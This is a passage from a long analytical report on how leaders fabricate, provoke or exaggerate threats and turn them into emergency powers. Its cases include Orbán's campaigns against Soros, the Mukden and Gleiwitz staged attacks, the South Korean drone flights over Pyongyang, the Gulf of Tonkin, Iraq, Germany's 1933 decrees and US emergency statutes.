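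The theory is plausible, but related experiments have often failed to replicate. Most of the failed attempts tested belief in conspiracies or other hidden forces, so they bear most directly on the election experiment. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of −0.05 standard deviations, practically zero. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, found no effect in six online experiments. The first of these, with 272 people, lowered participants' sense of control but still didn't increase their belief in conspiracies.

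Many researchers in this field ask people to recall a time when they lacked control. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues examined more than a thousand such memories and ran an experiment with 506 people in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (2024). They found that the task also changes people's emotions and brings up quite different kinds of experience, which raises doubts about the method. Those doubts don't apply to the 2008 experiment, which used statements instead of memories.

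*Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* reports that the combined studies showed a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies and none on conspiracy belief in general. The election experiment measured belief in specific conspiracies, so its result may partly hold up. But a small effect on students is weak evidence for claims about how nations behave.

A loss of control also doesn't necessarily help whoever is in power. In four of five experiments in *Political change as group-based control*, people whose sense of control was threatened became less willing to support traditional parties when they were thinking about an economic or political crisis. Anxious people may want someone to blame, and the government is usually the most obvious target.

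### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary relied on enemy figures more openly than any other in the European Union. Orbán returned to power in 2010, when his party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and left the opposition fragmented. His American campaign consultants, Arthur Finkelstein and George Birnbaum, then had to keep supporters motivated without a serious opponent. In a 2019 BuzzFeed News article by Hannes Grassegger, Birnbaum said they had looked for an enemy and settled on George Soros.

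Soros, a Hungarian-born American investor and Holocaust survivor, funded human rights groups and a university in Budapest. His foundation had once paid for Orbán to study at Oxford. He lived abroad and couldn't vote or run for office in Hungary, so he was close to the ideal target in Glaeser's model. In 2017 the government put up posters of him grinning and urged Hungarians not to let him have the last laugh. It also sent voters a questionnaire about a "Soros plan" to settle migrants in Europe.

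The government said that Soros was using his wealth to change Hungary's policy, and that it was defending the country's right to decide who could live there. The claim had some basis, since Soros had written in 2015 that the EU should accept at least a million asylum seekers a year, and the groups he funded opposed the government's border policy. But he had no means of imposing such a plan, and he said that the questionnaire distorted his views. The government had therefore exaggerated the threat, though it drew on opinions he really held. Hungary's main Jewish organisation asked the government to stop the posters because they were stirring up antisemitism. The government denied that it intended this and pointed to its good relations with Israel.

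Officials also called the government's critics, including human rights groups and independent journalists, Soros's agents. The 2018 "Stop Soros" law made organising certain kinds of help for asylum seekers punishable by up to a year in prison. The EU's highest court later ruled against both that law and an earlier one that had driven most of Soros's university to Vienna.

Orbán added Brussels and then Ukraine to his list of enemies. After winning a fourth consecutive term in April 2022, he told supporters that they had beaten the left at home and abroad, the Brussels bureaucrats, Soros's money, the international media and even the Ukrainian president. A 2023 law created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence. The government justified the office by pointing to money the opposition received from an American-based group during the 2022 campaign. The opposition's candidate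 for prime minister had confirmed the payments, so the concern had a factual basis. But the office also opened inquiries into an anti-corruption organisation and a news site that had investigated the government.

Alongside these campaigns, the government ruled largely by decree. It declared a "state of danger" in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and apart from a few months that summer and autumn, one has been in force ever since. When the pandemic no longer justified it, parliament amended the constitution in May 2022 to allow a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country. Orbán declared a state of danger on those grounds the same day. He said the war in Ukraine threatened Hungary's security, energy supply and economy, and the government had to be able to act immediately. Parliament kept renewing it, and it was still in force when Hungarians voted in 2026.

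The pandemic and the war were real threats, which the government mostly exploited by issuing decrees that went well beyond either danger. In 2020 one decree took vehicle tax revenue away from local councils, several of which the opposition had just won. The government said it needed the money to fight the pandemic. In 2022 another made it hard for teachers to hold an effective strike, and the government said this protected children's education. Fidesz had the votes to pass almost any of these measures through parliament, so the decrees mainly spared it delay and debate.

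Orbán won four elections in a row, but it is hard to know how many of them he won because he campaigned against enemies. For much of that time the economy was growing, his allies controlled most of the media, and he had rewritten the electoral rules. These campaigns also sometimes failed. In 2016 the government held a referendum against EU migrant quotas. Almost everyone who cast a valid vote sided with the government, but turnout was too low for the result to have legal force.

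Orbán's main challenger in the April 2026 election was Péter Magyar, who had belonged to the Fidesz elite until 2024. The government said Magyar and his party, Tisza, were puppets of Brussels and Kyiv who would drag Hungary into the war. Magyar talked mostly about corruption, hospitals and the cost of living. Tisza won two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded that night.

Both models may help explain why the method failed. Magyar opposed sending weapons to Ukraine and fast-tracking its entry into the EU, and promised to keep the fence that Orbán had built against migrants. That left the government with fewer differences between the parties to exploit in its stories about foreigners, although it did seize on a Tisza survey in which most respondents favoured Ukraine's membership. Magyar was also a conservative from Orbán's own camp. Fidesz voters who were tired of Orbán could remove him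 without putting the left in power, much as villagers in India can reject a bad leader when the office is certain to stay with their group.

Voters' experience of Orbán's government may be a simpler explanation for most of the result. Inflation had passed 25% in early 2023, the economy had barely grown since, and the EU was withholding billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law. After sixteen years, voters could weigh the government's record against its warnings about foreign governments. More than a third of them still voted for Fidesz, so warnings about an enemy may have continued to persuade Orbán's most loyal supporters after they stopped persuading the country as a whole.

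## Documented cases of fabricated, provoked and exaggerated threats

Orbán's government exaggerated George Soros's power. In other cases, officials staged an attack, tried to provoke one, or told the public about one on poor evidence. It is usually easy to show that a leader benefited, but much harder to show what the leader knew and wanted, and only a few such accusations have solid proof.

### Staged attacks

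On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, set off a small explosion beside the line near Mukden, now Shenyang. They blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked a Chinese garrison that night. The blast did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. Within five months the army had occupied most of Manchuria.

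A League of Nations commission reported in 1932 that the Japanese operation was not legitimate self-defence, but that the officers on the spot might have thought it was. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal found in 1948 that officers had planned the incident, and in 1956 one of the plotters, Hanaya Tadashi, described the plan in a magazine article. The proof is strong, but it concerns army officers, not the head of government. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered the attack, tried to limit the fighting, and fell in December 1931.

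On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a radio station in the German border town of Gleiwitz and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning, and Hitler told parliament that Poles had attacked the border. Alfred Naujocks, who led the SS team, described the operation in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials in 1945. The prosecutors also had notes of a speech from 22 August 1939, in which Hitler promised his commanders a propaganda reason for the war and said the reason didn't have to be plausible.

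A participant confessed to the fake attack, and a record shows Hitler explaining its purpose in advance. Evidence of intent is rarely stronger. But Hitler already had unlimited power and had no election or rival to worry about. He wanted the war for its own sake, not to gain power, and used the fake attack to justify it.

The Philippines in 1972 fits the argument about power at home much better, but the evidence is weaker. President Ferdinand Marcos was in the last term the constitution allowed him. On the evening of 22 September, gunmen shot at the car of his defence secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, who was unhurt because he was riding in another car. Marcos announced martial law the next day, and his government gave the ambush as one of its reasons. In February 1986, while leading the revolt that drove Marcos out, Enrile said the ambush was faked, but in his 2012 memoir he insisted it was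 real.

Each statement suited Enrile when he made it. In 1986 he was publicly breaking with Marcos, and by 2012 he was president of the Senate with a reputation to protect. The martial law proclamation is dated 21 September, a day before the shooting, so Marcos had apparently already decided to impose it. The ambush therefore probably didn't cause martial law, but the date doesn't show who fired the shots.

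### The Russian apartment bombings

In September 1999, bombs in apartment buildings in Buynaksk, Moscow and Volgodonsk killed about 300 people. Vladimir Putin had become prime minister a month earlier. The government blamed Islamist militants based in Chechnya and sent the army back into the republic. Putin's approval rose from about 31% in August to nearly 80% in November. Critics, including the former security officer Alexander Litvinenko and the American journalist David Satter, have accused the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of planting the bombs.

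Their best evidence comes from the city of Ryazan. On 22 September residents found sacks and a detonator in the basement of their building, and a local bomb expert's test detected hexogen, a military explosive. Two days later, as police were closing in on suspects who turned out to work for the FSB, the agency's director said it had been running a training exercise with sacks of sugar. Critics also point out that the speaker of parliament announced an explosion in Volgodonsk three days before the apartment bombing there. Parliament voted down proposals for an inquiry, and a court jailed Mikhail Trepashkin, a lawyer who was investigating the bombings, for disclosing state secrets.

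The government's defenders can point out that Russian courts convicted several militants from the North Caucasus, two of whom received life sentences in 2004 for the Moscow and Volgodonsk attacks. Fighters from Chechnya had invaded neighbouring Dagestan in August 1999, so the government already had grounds for a war. There was also a smaller explosion in Volgodonsk on 12 September, which may be what the speaker had heard about. The FSB says the test that detected explosives in Ryazan was faulty, and Putin has called the accusation insane.

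No court ruling, archival document or participant's confession has established that the Russian state planted the bombs. The Ryazan incident is hard to dismiss as evidence that it did, but obstruction of inquiries doesn't prove guilt, because secretive agencies obstruct them for many reasons. The 2004 trial was held behind closed doors, so it is weak evidence for either side.

### South Korea's drones over Pyongyang

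South Korea is the best-documented recent case of a provoked threat. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, narrowly won the presidency in 2022 and never had a majority in parliament. In 2024, North Korea sent thousands of balloons carrying rubbish across the border. That October, South Korean military drones flew over Pyongyang at night and dropped leaflets attacking the North's leader, Kim Jong Un. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon decided to impose martial law as early as November 2022* (2025), prosecutors say the flights continued until 19 November and also covered sensitive places such as Wonsan and Nampo.

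North Korea made the flights public on 11 October and released photographs. South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, first denied them, then said he could not confirm them. According to SBS Star's *Former President Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years for Orchestrating Drone Incursion*, Yoon told reporters in November that such claims were absurd and not worth answering. The North threatened severe consequences, blew up two roads on its own territory and launched more balloons, but did not attack.

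Yoon declared martial law anyway, late on 3 December. In a televised speech he accused opposition lawmakers of sympathising with North Korea, though he mostly complained that they had impeached officials and cut his budget. Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted against martial law, according to *South Korean President Yoon declares end to martial law after six-hour chaos* (Son, 2024). *Yoon lifts martial law after parliamentary demand* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that he ended it about three and a half hours after the vote and six hours after his declaration. North Korea had not attacked, so the public had little to rally against.

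The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and his opponents won the presidency and appointed a special prosecutor. In November 2025 the prosecutor charged Yoon, Kim and Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, with aiding the enemy. The prosecutor had considered a more serious charge of inviting foreign aggression, but it required proof of collusion with a hostile state, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law*. On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years in prison and Yeo to 15.

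#### How the judges inferred a purpose

No published document shows Yoon ordering the flights to provoke an attack. Investigators reportedly obtained audio recordings about the flights (DW, *Did South Korea's ex-leader try to goad North into conflict?*, 2025), but in their public reasoning the judges relied mainly on evidence from Yeo's phone and on how Kim ran the operation.

In *The phone notes that reveal an alleged plan*, Seo, Lendon and Valerio quote the notes that prosecutors recovered. On 18 October Yeo wrote of the need to "create an unstable situation" or seize an opportunity. Another note listed places where the North would lose so much face that it would have to respond, including Pyongyang, two nuclear sites and Kim Jong Un's holiday homes. On 5 November he wrote, "Enemy action must come first." Yeo wrote the dated notes after the first flights, so they are better evidence of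 why the operation continued than of why it began.

On appeal, the Seoul High Court also drew on how the operation was conducted. OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다* gives the fullest account of its reasoning. Kim went ahead although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged caution, repeated the flights after a security problem emerged, and left out the president's own National Security Office. He also told the Joint Chiefs' head of operations to recommend military action immediately the next time balloons came, without informing the chairman. Officers involved in the operation began to suspect its purpose. One of them, Lee Seung-oh, testified that he warned Kim the flights would dangerously violate the armistice, and that Kim called them necessary, according to Soha's *Vụ thiết quân luật Hàn Quốc*.

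The most persuasive evidence is that Kim sent drones even when the North wasn't launching balloons, although he said he was responding to them. The trial judges thought this made sense only if he was trying to get a reaction from an enemy that had gone quiet, according to *The reason former President Yoon received the heavy sentence* (Choi, 2026).

The evidence against Yoon is less direct. The High Court held that he had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law, and that Kim could not have attempted it without Yoon's approval.

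#### The appeal and the defence

On 4 December 2026 the High Court upheld the finding about purpose but cut Yoon's and Kim's sentences to 23 years, and Yeo's to 10. Shin and Lee explain in *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot* that the court narrowed the offence of aiding the enemy to require actual harm to the country's military interests, not just a risk to soldiers and civilians. The needless use of military forces still counted as harm. The court also treated aiding the enemy and abuse of power as a single offence.

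The trial judges gave the defendants no credit for the North's restraint, because the defendants had done nothing to bring it about. The High Court did take into account that no clash had followed, according to Voice of America's *윤석열 전 한국 대통령, '평양 무인기' 항소심서 징역 23년*. One of the three High Court judges agreed with the majority about the purpose of the flights but wanted to dismiss the case, on the grounds that the drone operation was preparation for insurrection, for which Yoon was already on trial.

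Yoon's lawyers call the flights a legitimate response to 7,000 balloons that endangered people, airports and government buildings (Ahn, 2026, *Yoon's defense team breaks down after 30-year sentence*). They also say he neither ordered nor later approved the flights (Vaid, 2026, *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north*). These claims could both be true, but the High Court found it hard to believe that a commander-in-chief had known nothing. In his final statement, Yoon said he had declared martial law because the opposition was paralysing the state, and that he was on trial because the opposition now ran the government (Pressian, *윤석열, '평양무인기 작전' 2심 징역 23년…1심보다 7년 감형*).

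Kim Yong-dae, who commanded the drone unit, called the flights pure self-defence and said he had begun adapting the drones in June 2024. Even the prosecutors accepted that he didn't know of any link to martial law, according to OhmyNews' *내란보다 중죄"… 특검, '평양 무인기' 윤석열 징역 30년 구형*. If the courts are right, a few men at the top used the unit for a purpose its commander didn't know about.

Yeo says the courts misread his notes. According to Financial News' *Yeo In-hyung* (2026), he testified that the 5 November note recorded how strongly senior officers opposed martial law. This could explain a passage about the commanders' "common opinion", but it doesn't obviously explain a list of targets chosen to force a response.

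The largest remaining problem is when the plan for martial law began. The judges in the drone case think Yoon and the others were discussing martial law by September 2024. In February 2026 a different court sentenced Yoon to life for leading an insurrection, but rejected the claim that he had been preparing martial law for about a year. The court thought the measures were too crude for that, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*. It dated the plan to two days before the declaration, a finding the prosecutors have appealed, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026). If the February court is right, the October flights can't have been part of a settled plan for martial law, though Yoon might have wanted a crisis before deciding how to use it.

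The High Court is due to rule on the insurrection appeal in January 2027, and Yoon's lawyers plan to take the drone case to the Supreme Court, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. The courts heard most of the drone case in private to protect military secrets and have not published the judgments. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence, but two panels of judges have seen it and reached the same conclusion about the purpose of the flights.

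### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election that November, ordered air strikes, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in South-East Asia. Only two senators voted against the resolution.

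The second attack almost certainly never happened. For *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok reexamined the messages that his employer, the National Security Agency (NSA), had intercepted at the time. He found that on 4 August the North Vietnamese were salvaging boats damaged two days earlier. The agency had left most of the relevant intercepts out of its reports and misread others. He concluded that this had denied officials "the complete and objective narrative" of the night, but he found no document explaining why it was done.

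In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director praised Hanyok's case that there had been no attack but disputed his account of how the agency had handled the intelligence. Hanyok defended his findings in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Some witnesses believed that boats had been there. The naval magazine *Proceedings* (2010) cites two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water. But the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap later said that nothing had happened, and Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, came to agree.

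The sailors probably made an honest mistake on a dark night with unreliable sonar. Within hours the patrol's commander cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful, and suggested a full review before any further action. He later said he believed there had been an attack, and officials in Washington relied on the intercepts, but they told the public that the attack was certain. McNamara also told senators that the navy knew nothing of any South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast, although the United States was running such raids. Johnson's government therefore exaggerated a real conflict by presenting a doubtful attack as fact and leaving out the raids that might have provoked the first attack. Nobody has shown that Johnson knew the second attack was imaginary when he ordered the strikes.

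### Iraq and the theory of threat inflation

In 2002 and early 2003, George W. Bush's administration told Americans that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and had links to al-Qaeda. After the invasion, American-led inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) used the case to explain how to recognise an inflated threat. He looked for claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, worst-case claims on many largely unrelated questions, double standards in judging evidence, and circular reasoning. For example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

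Kaufmann asked why open debate had not corrected the claims made for war, even though information that undermined them was available before the invasion. He gave five reasons: the government controlled the intelligence, people defer to presidents on foreign affairs, politicians can frame an issue to suit themselves, the press and the opposition did their jobs badly, and Americans were still frightened after September 11.

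Critics mostly dispute this explanation, not his claim that officials inflated the threat. Ronald Krebs proposed a different account of why the debate failed (Krebs and Kaufmann, *Correspondence*, 2005). *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), as its title suggests, puts more weight on a kind of patriotism that made it difficult to oppose a war, and argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains the failure. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the problem to interest groups. A few organisations gain a great deal from military spending while everyone else pays a little, so those who benefit from alarm have the most reason to speak. On that view, a threat can be exaggerated without any scheme by the leader, as the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union was in the 1950s.

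Whether Bush lied is a separate question. His administration said it had relied on its intelligence agencies, which concluded in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been badly wrong, but found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgments. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the intelligence had broadly supported the administration's statements about chemical and biological weapons, though officials often left out the analysts' doubts. The committee also reported that the intelligence had not supported claims that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

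A leader who inflates a threat may therefore sincerely believe in it, and exaggerate the evidence because the real evidence seems too dull or complicated to persuade anyone. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, places the campaign in a long tradition of overstatement by governments that want sacrifices from the public. Most Americans approved of Bush in 2002, so he wasn't in political trouble at home. Kaufmann thinks Bush and his senior officials had wanted to change Iraq's government since early 2001, which would explain why they exaggerated even if they didn't need votes.

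### Why elected leaders might deceive their own people

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) that leaders rarely lie to each other, because governments distrust one another too much for lies to work. They lie more to their own people, who tend to believe them. He expected this especially from democratic leaders who want to fight wars of choice in distant places, since unlike autocrats they need public consent.

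One of Mearsheimer's examples is Franklin Roosevelt. In September 1941 a German submarine fired at the American destroyer *Greer*. Roosevelt called the attack unprovoked. He did not mention that the ship had been tracking the submarine and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which had dropped depth charges on the submarine. Mearsheimer thinks Roosevelt did this because he believed the United States needed to enter the war, not to stay in office.

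John Schuessler made a similar argument in *Deceit on the Road to War* (2015). A president who expects a quick victory with few losses can argue for war openly. If the war looks long, with heavy losses, the public may refuse to support it, and the president is then tempted to exaggerate the danger and make the enemy seem to have started the fighting. Schuessler applies this to Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush, and thinks deception may sometimes serve the country, as it arguably did against Nazi Germany.

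Dan Reiter replied in 2012 that the voters a leader is tempted to deceive can also punish deception, and that a free press and an opposition make a deceptive leader more likely to be caught. He also doubted that Roosevelt had deceived Americans into war. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war. A reviewer in the *Oxonian Review* objected that Mearsheimer counts only outright falsehoods as lies, which makes lying look rarer than other ways of misleading people.

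Both sides may be right in different cases. The fear of exposure should deter a leader who expects an investigation soon, but it does little to deter one who expects to win before any investigation. Counts of known lies are also hard to compare between democracies and autocracies, because democracies are much more likely to open their archives.

### How long exposure takes

| Case | What established it | Time taken |
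|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | War crimes tribunal, then a plotter's account | 17 and 25 years |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | Affidavit by the team's leader | 6 years |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | The NSA historian's study | 41 years until publication |
| Philippines, 1972 | Not established (Enrile's admission, later withdrawn) | 13 years until the admission |
| Russia, 1999 | Not established | Disputed after 27 years |
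| Iraq, 2002–03 | American-led weapons inspectors | About 18 months |
| South Korea, 2024 | Two court rulings, not yet final | 20 months until the first verdict |

In most cases where the truth came out, the people responsible had lost power. Allied prosecutors could question German and Japanese officers because both countries had lost the war. Enrile spoke while Marcos was losing power. In South Korea, Yoon's opponents controlled the parliament that appointed the special prosecutor, and investigators could search the phones of men who had recently run the army.

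An institution that survives has reason to delay disclosure. Officers doubted the second Tonkin attack from the first night and senators questioned it in 1968, but Hanyok's study remained classified for more than four years after he finished it in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that senior NSA officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq.

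A government that provokes a real enemy also can't control what that enemy reveals. North Korea published photographs within days of the first flights, including one of a drone stuck in a tree. Whistleblowers from the drone unit later gave details to an opposition lawmaker who was a retired general. A staged attack at home can involve fewer people and no foreign government, so it may stay hidden for longer.

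### Telling a manufactured threat from an honest error

Governments make many honest mistakes about danger, and a false alarm can look suspicious afterwards because somebody nearly always benefited. Some signs are more useful than others:

- Officials act in ways that don't fit the reason they give, as when Kim Yong-hyun answered balloons that nobody was launching.
- They bypass the people whose job is to check them, such as the Joint Chiefs.
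- What they write privately differs from what they tell the public.
- Their mistakes all point the same way, even on unrelated questions. Honest errors should sometimes understate the danger.
- They hide or ignore evidence that would correct the mistake.

None of these is conclusive. Real secret operations also bypass the usual channels, and analysts who share a wrong assumption will all err in the same direction. Many foreign governments also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Having a plan ready doesn't prove much either. Johnson's aides had drafted a congressional resolution months before the Tonkin incident, but officials draft plans for many crises that never happen.

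A sign that a threat was manufactured is strong evidence only if we would see it much less often when the threat is real. A jump in the leader's ratings is almost no evidence, since a real attack can produce one too. A private list of targets that, if attacked, would force an enemy to respond is much harder to explain innocently, provided the list is authentic. Checking authenticity is more pressing now that AI can forge documents and recordings.

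A court can often establish the purpose of an action from orders, timing and what people did, without settling why the leader wanted it. In Yoon's insurrection case, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection*, the judges held that he might have wanted to resolve what he saw as a national crisis, but that he sent troops to paralyse parliament. They found too little evidence that he meant to extend his term. They could convict him without deciding whether he sincerely believed he was saving the country.

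### Why the known cases mislead

The known cases are a biased sample because failed schemes are more likely to be discovered. Suppose leaders tried 50 schemes, of which 30 worked and 20 failed. Investigators eventually get the records of 70% of the failures, because those leaders lose power, but only 10% of the successes. They would then know of 14 failures and 3 successes. A historian relying on these cases would conclude that more than four in five schemes fail, even though 60% succeeded.

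The sample is distorted in other ways. Staged attacks are more likely to be remembered than exaggerated reports, which may leave no evidence except a speech. Provocations are easy to miss because the enemy's attack is real and the leader can deny having wanted it. Countries with independent courts and open archives produce more proven cases than countries where investigators risk prison, even if leaders in the more open countries use these tactics less often.

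Because the record has gaps, nobody can say how common manufactured threats are. Those gaps aren't evidence for any particular accusation. If missing evidence counted as a sign of a cover-up, a government that had told the truth could never clear itself.

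## How a threat becomes legal power

Finding out whether a leader manufactured a threat often takes years, while an emergency decree can take effect the night it is issued. Safeguards therefore have to work before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Most are rules about who may declare an emergency, what it allows the government to do, and how it ends.

### The parts of an emergency law

About 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that all such provisions must specify, at least implicitly, what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who can end it, who checks that the government is acting legally, who exercises the emergency powers, and what those powers are.

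The constitutional grounds for declaring an emergency have broadened. In 1950, 7% of constitutions with emergency provisions mentioned disasters, and 38% did by 2017. About a quarter now allow an emergency for "general danger", which can cover almost anything. Four out of five let the head of state declare an emergency, and just over half require someone else, usually the legislature, to approve it.

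An emergency declaration typically lets the government restrict movement, protest and strikes. Many constitutions also allow it to censor the press, search homes without a warrant, use soldiers at home or rule by decree. The Roman Republic limited its emergency rulers to six months. By 2017, only 36% of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to extend it, up from 19% in 1979.

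A strict limit on emergency powers can be useless if another limit is loose. A parliament's right to end an emergency offers little protection if the president can dissolve parliament first, and only 15% of emergency provisions forbid that. Germany's constitution allowed it in 1933.

### Germany in 1933

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary if public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights. A minister also had to sign the order. The president had to tell the Reichstag, the elected parliament, immediately and withdraw the measures if it told him to. The constitution called for a law to settle the details, but parliament never passed one.

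Another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted to cancel an economic decree, so President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a revised version of the decree. After that, chancellors without a majority governed by decree. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. Rule by decree was already routine when Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Two days later, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag at Hitler's request and called an election for 5 March.

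On the night of 27 February the Reichstag building burned. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe inside, a Dutch former communist who said he had set the fire alone. The government called the fire the signal for a communist uprising. A court later convicted van der Lubbe but acquitted the four communists on trial with him. Most historians think he acted alone, though some still suspect Nazi involvement. Hitler's government therefore either inflated the threat or, if Nazis helped him, fabricated it. The law would have worked the same way in either case, because Article 48 did not require the government to show anyone evidence of an uprising.

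Hindenburg signed the decree the next day. It suspended personal liberty, free speech, the right to meet and organise, the privacy of post and telephones, and protection against searches and seizure of property. It had no end date and gave detainees no right to a hearing. It also let the national government take over any state government that failed to keep order. Police and Nazi stormtroopers arrested thousands of communists and other opponents within weeks, during the election campaign.

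Even so, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote, which gave them 288 of the 647 seats. Their nationalist allies won 52, for a combined majority of 340. Over the next few days Hitler's government used the decree to take over the states it did not already control.

Hitler then asked the Reichstag for the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Passing it required two-thirds of members to attend and two-thirds of those attending to vote in favour. If all 647 members had attended, Hitler would have needed 432 votes, 92 more than his coalition had. But the 81 Communists were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were missing. With 538 members present, he needed only 359 votes, 19 more than his coalition had. The Reichstag also changed its rules to count members who stayed away without an excuse as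 present, so that a boycott could not block the vote.

On 23 March, with stormtroopers in the hall, the Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. The 444 votes would have been enough even if every member had been present, so the arrests alone did not decide the result. Hitler also needed the votes of the Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties. They supported the Act because he promised to respect the churches and the courts, and because they feared what would happen if they refused.

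| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The president, not the chancellor, decides | Hindenburg signed within a day |
| The Reichstag can cancel a decree | It was already dissolved, and the new one had a government majority |
| A law sets limits on the powers | Parliament had never passed one |
| The states govern themselves | The decree let the national government replace their leaders |
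| Changing the constitution takes two-thirds | Arrests lowered the number of votes required, and intimidation helped to supply them |
| Courts protect basic rights | The decree suspended those rights, and judges left it to the president to decide whether an emergency existed |

Few of these steps required the government to break an explicit rule, although lawyers have since questioned whether the Enabling Act was valid. The act also needed the approval of the upper house, which represented the state governments, and Hitler had just replaced several of those governments.

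Germany's present constitution fixes most of these flaws. Emergency rules added in 1968 normally require a two-thirds vote in parliament to declare that the country is under attack. Nobody can dissolve parliament while that emergency lasts, and the government may not interfere with the work of the Constitutional Court.

### Emergency statutes in the United States

The US Constitution has few emergency provisions. It allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine a detention, during a rebellion or invasion. Most other emergency powers come from more than a hundred provisions that Congress has passed over two centuries. Four statutes matter most here:

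| Statute | What triggers it | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which the Act does not define | Use of powers in other statutes that the president names | After a year, unless the president renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | Control over foreign property, transactions and trade | With the emergency |
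| Alien Enemies Act (1798) | A declared war, or an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government | Detention and removal of that country's citizens | No fixed date |
| Insurrection Act (1807) | Insurrection, or obstruction of the law | Use of troops inside the country | No fixed date |

Congress meant to keep the power to end a national emergency by a simple majority in each house. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes could not bind the president, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress refused most of the money he wanted for a wall. Both houses voted to end it, he vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. A president with the support of 34 of 100 senators can therefore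 renew an emergency every year.

#### Tariffs

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies, mostly over illegal drugs, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that no president had used the act for tariffs before.

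The government pointed out that IEEPA lets the president "regulate" or even prohibit imports, and argued that a tariff is milder than a ban. It also relied on a 1975 appeals court ruling that read the same words in an earlier statute as allowing some tariffs. According to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*, the government presented the case as one about presidential power in foreign affairs and emergencies, and cited President Nixon's temporary tariffs of the early 1970s.

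On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax, and that the government could not name any statute in which it did. None of the other powers IEEPA lists raises money. The act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

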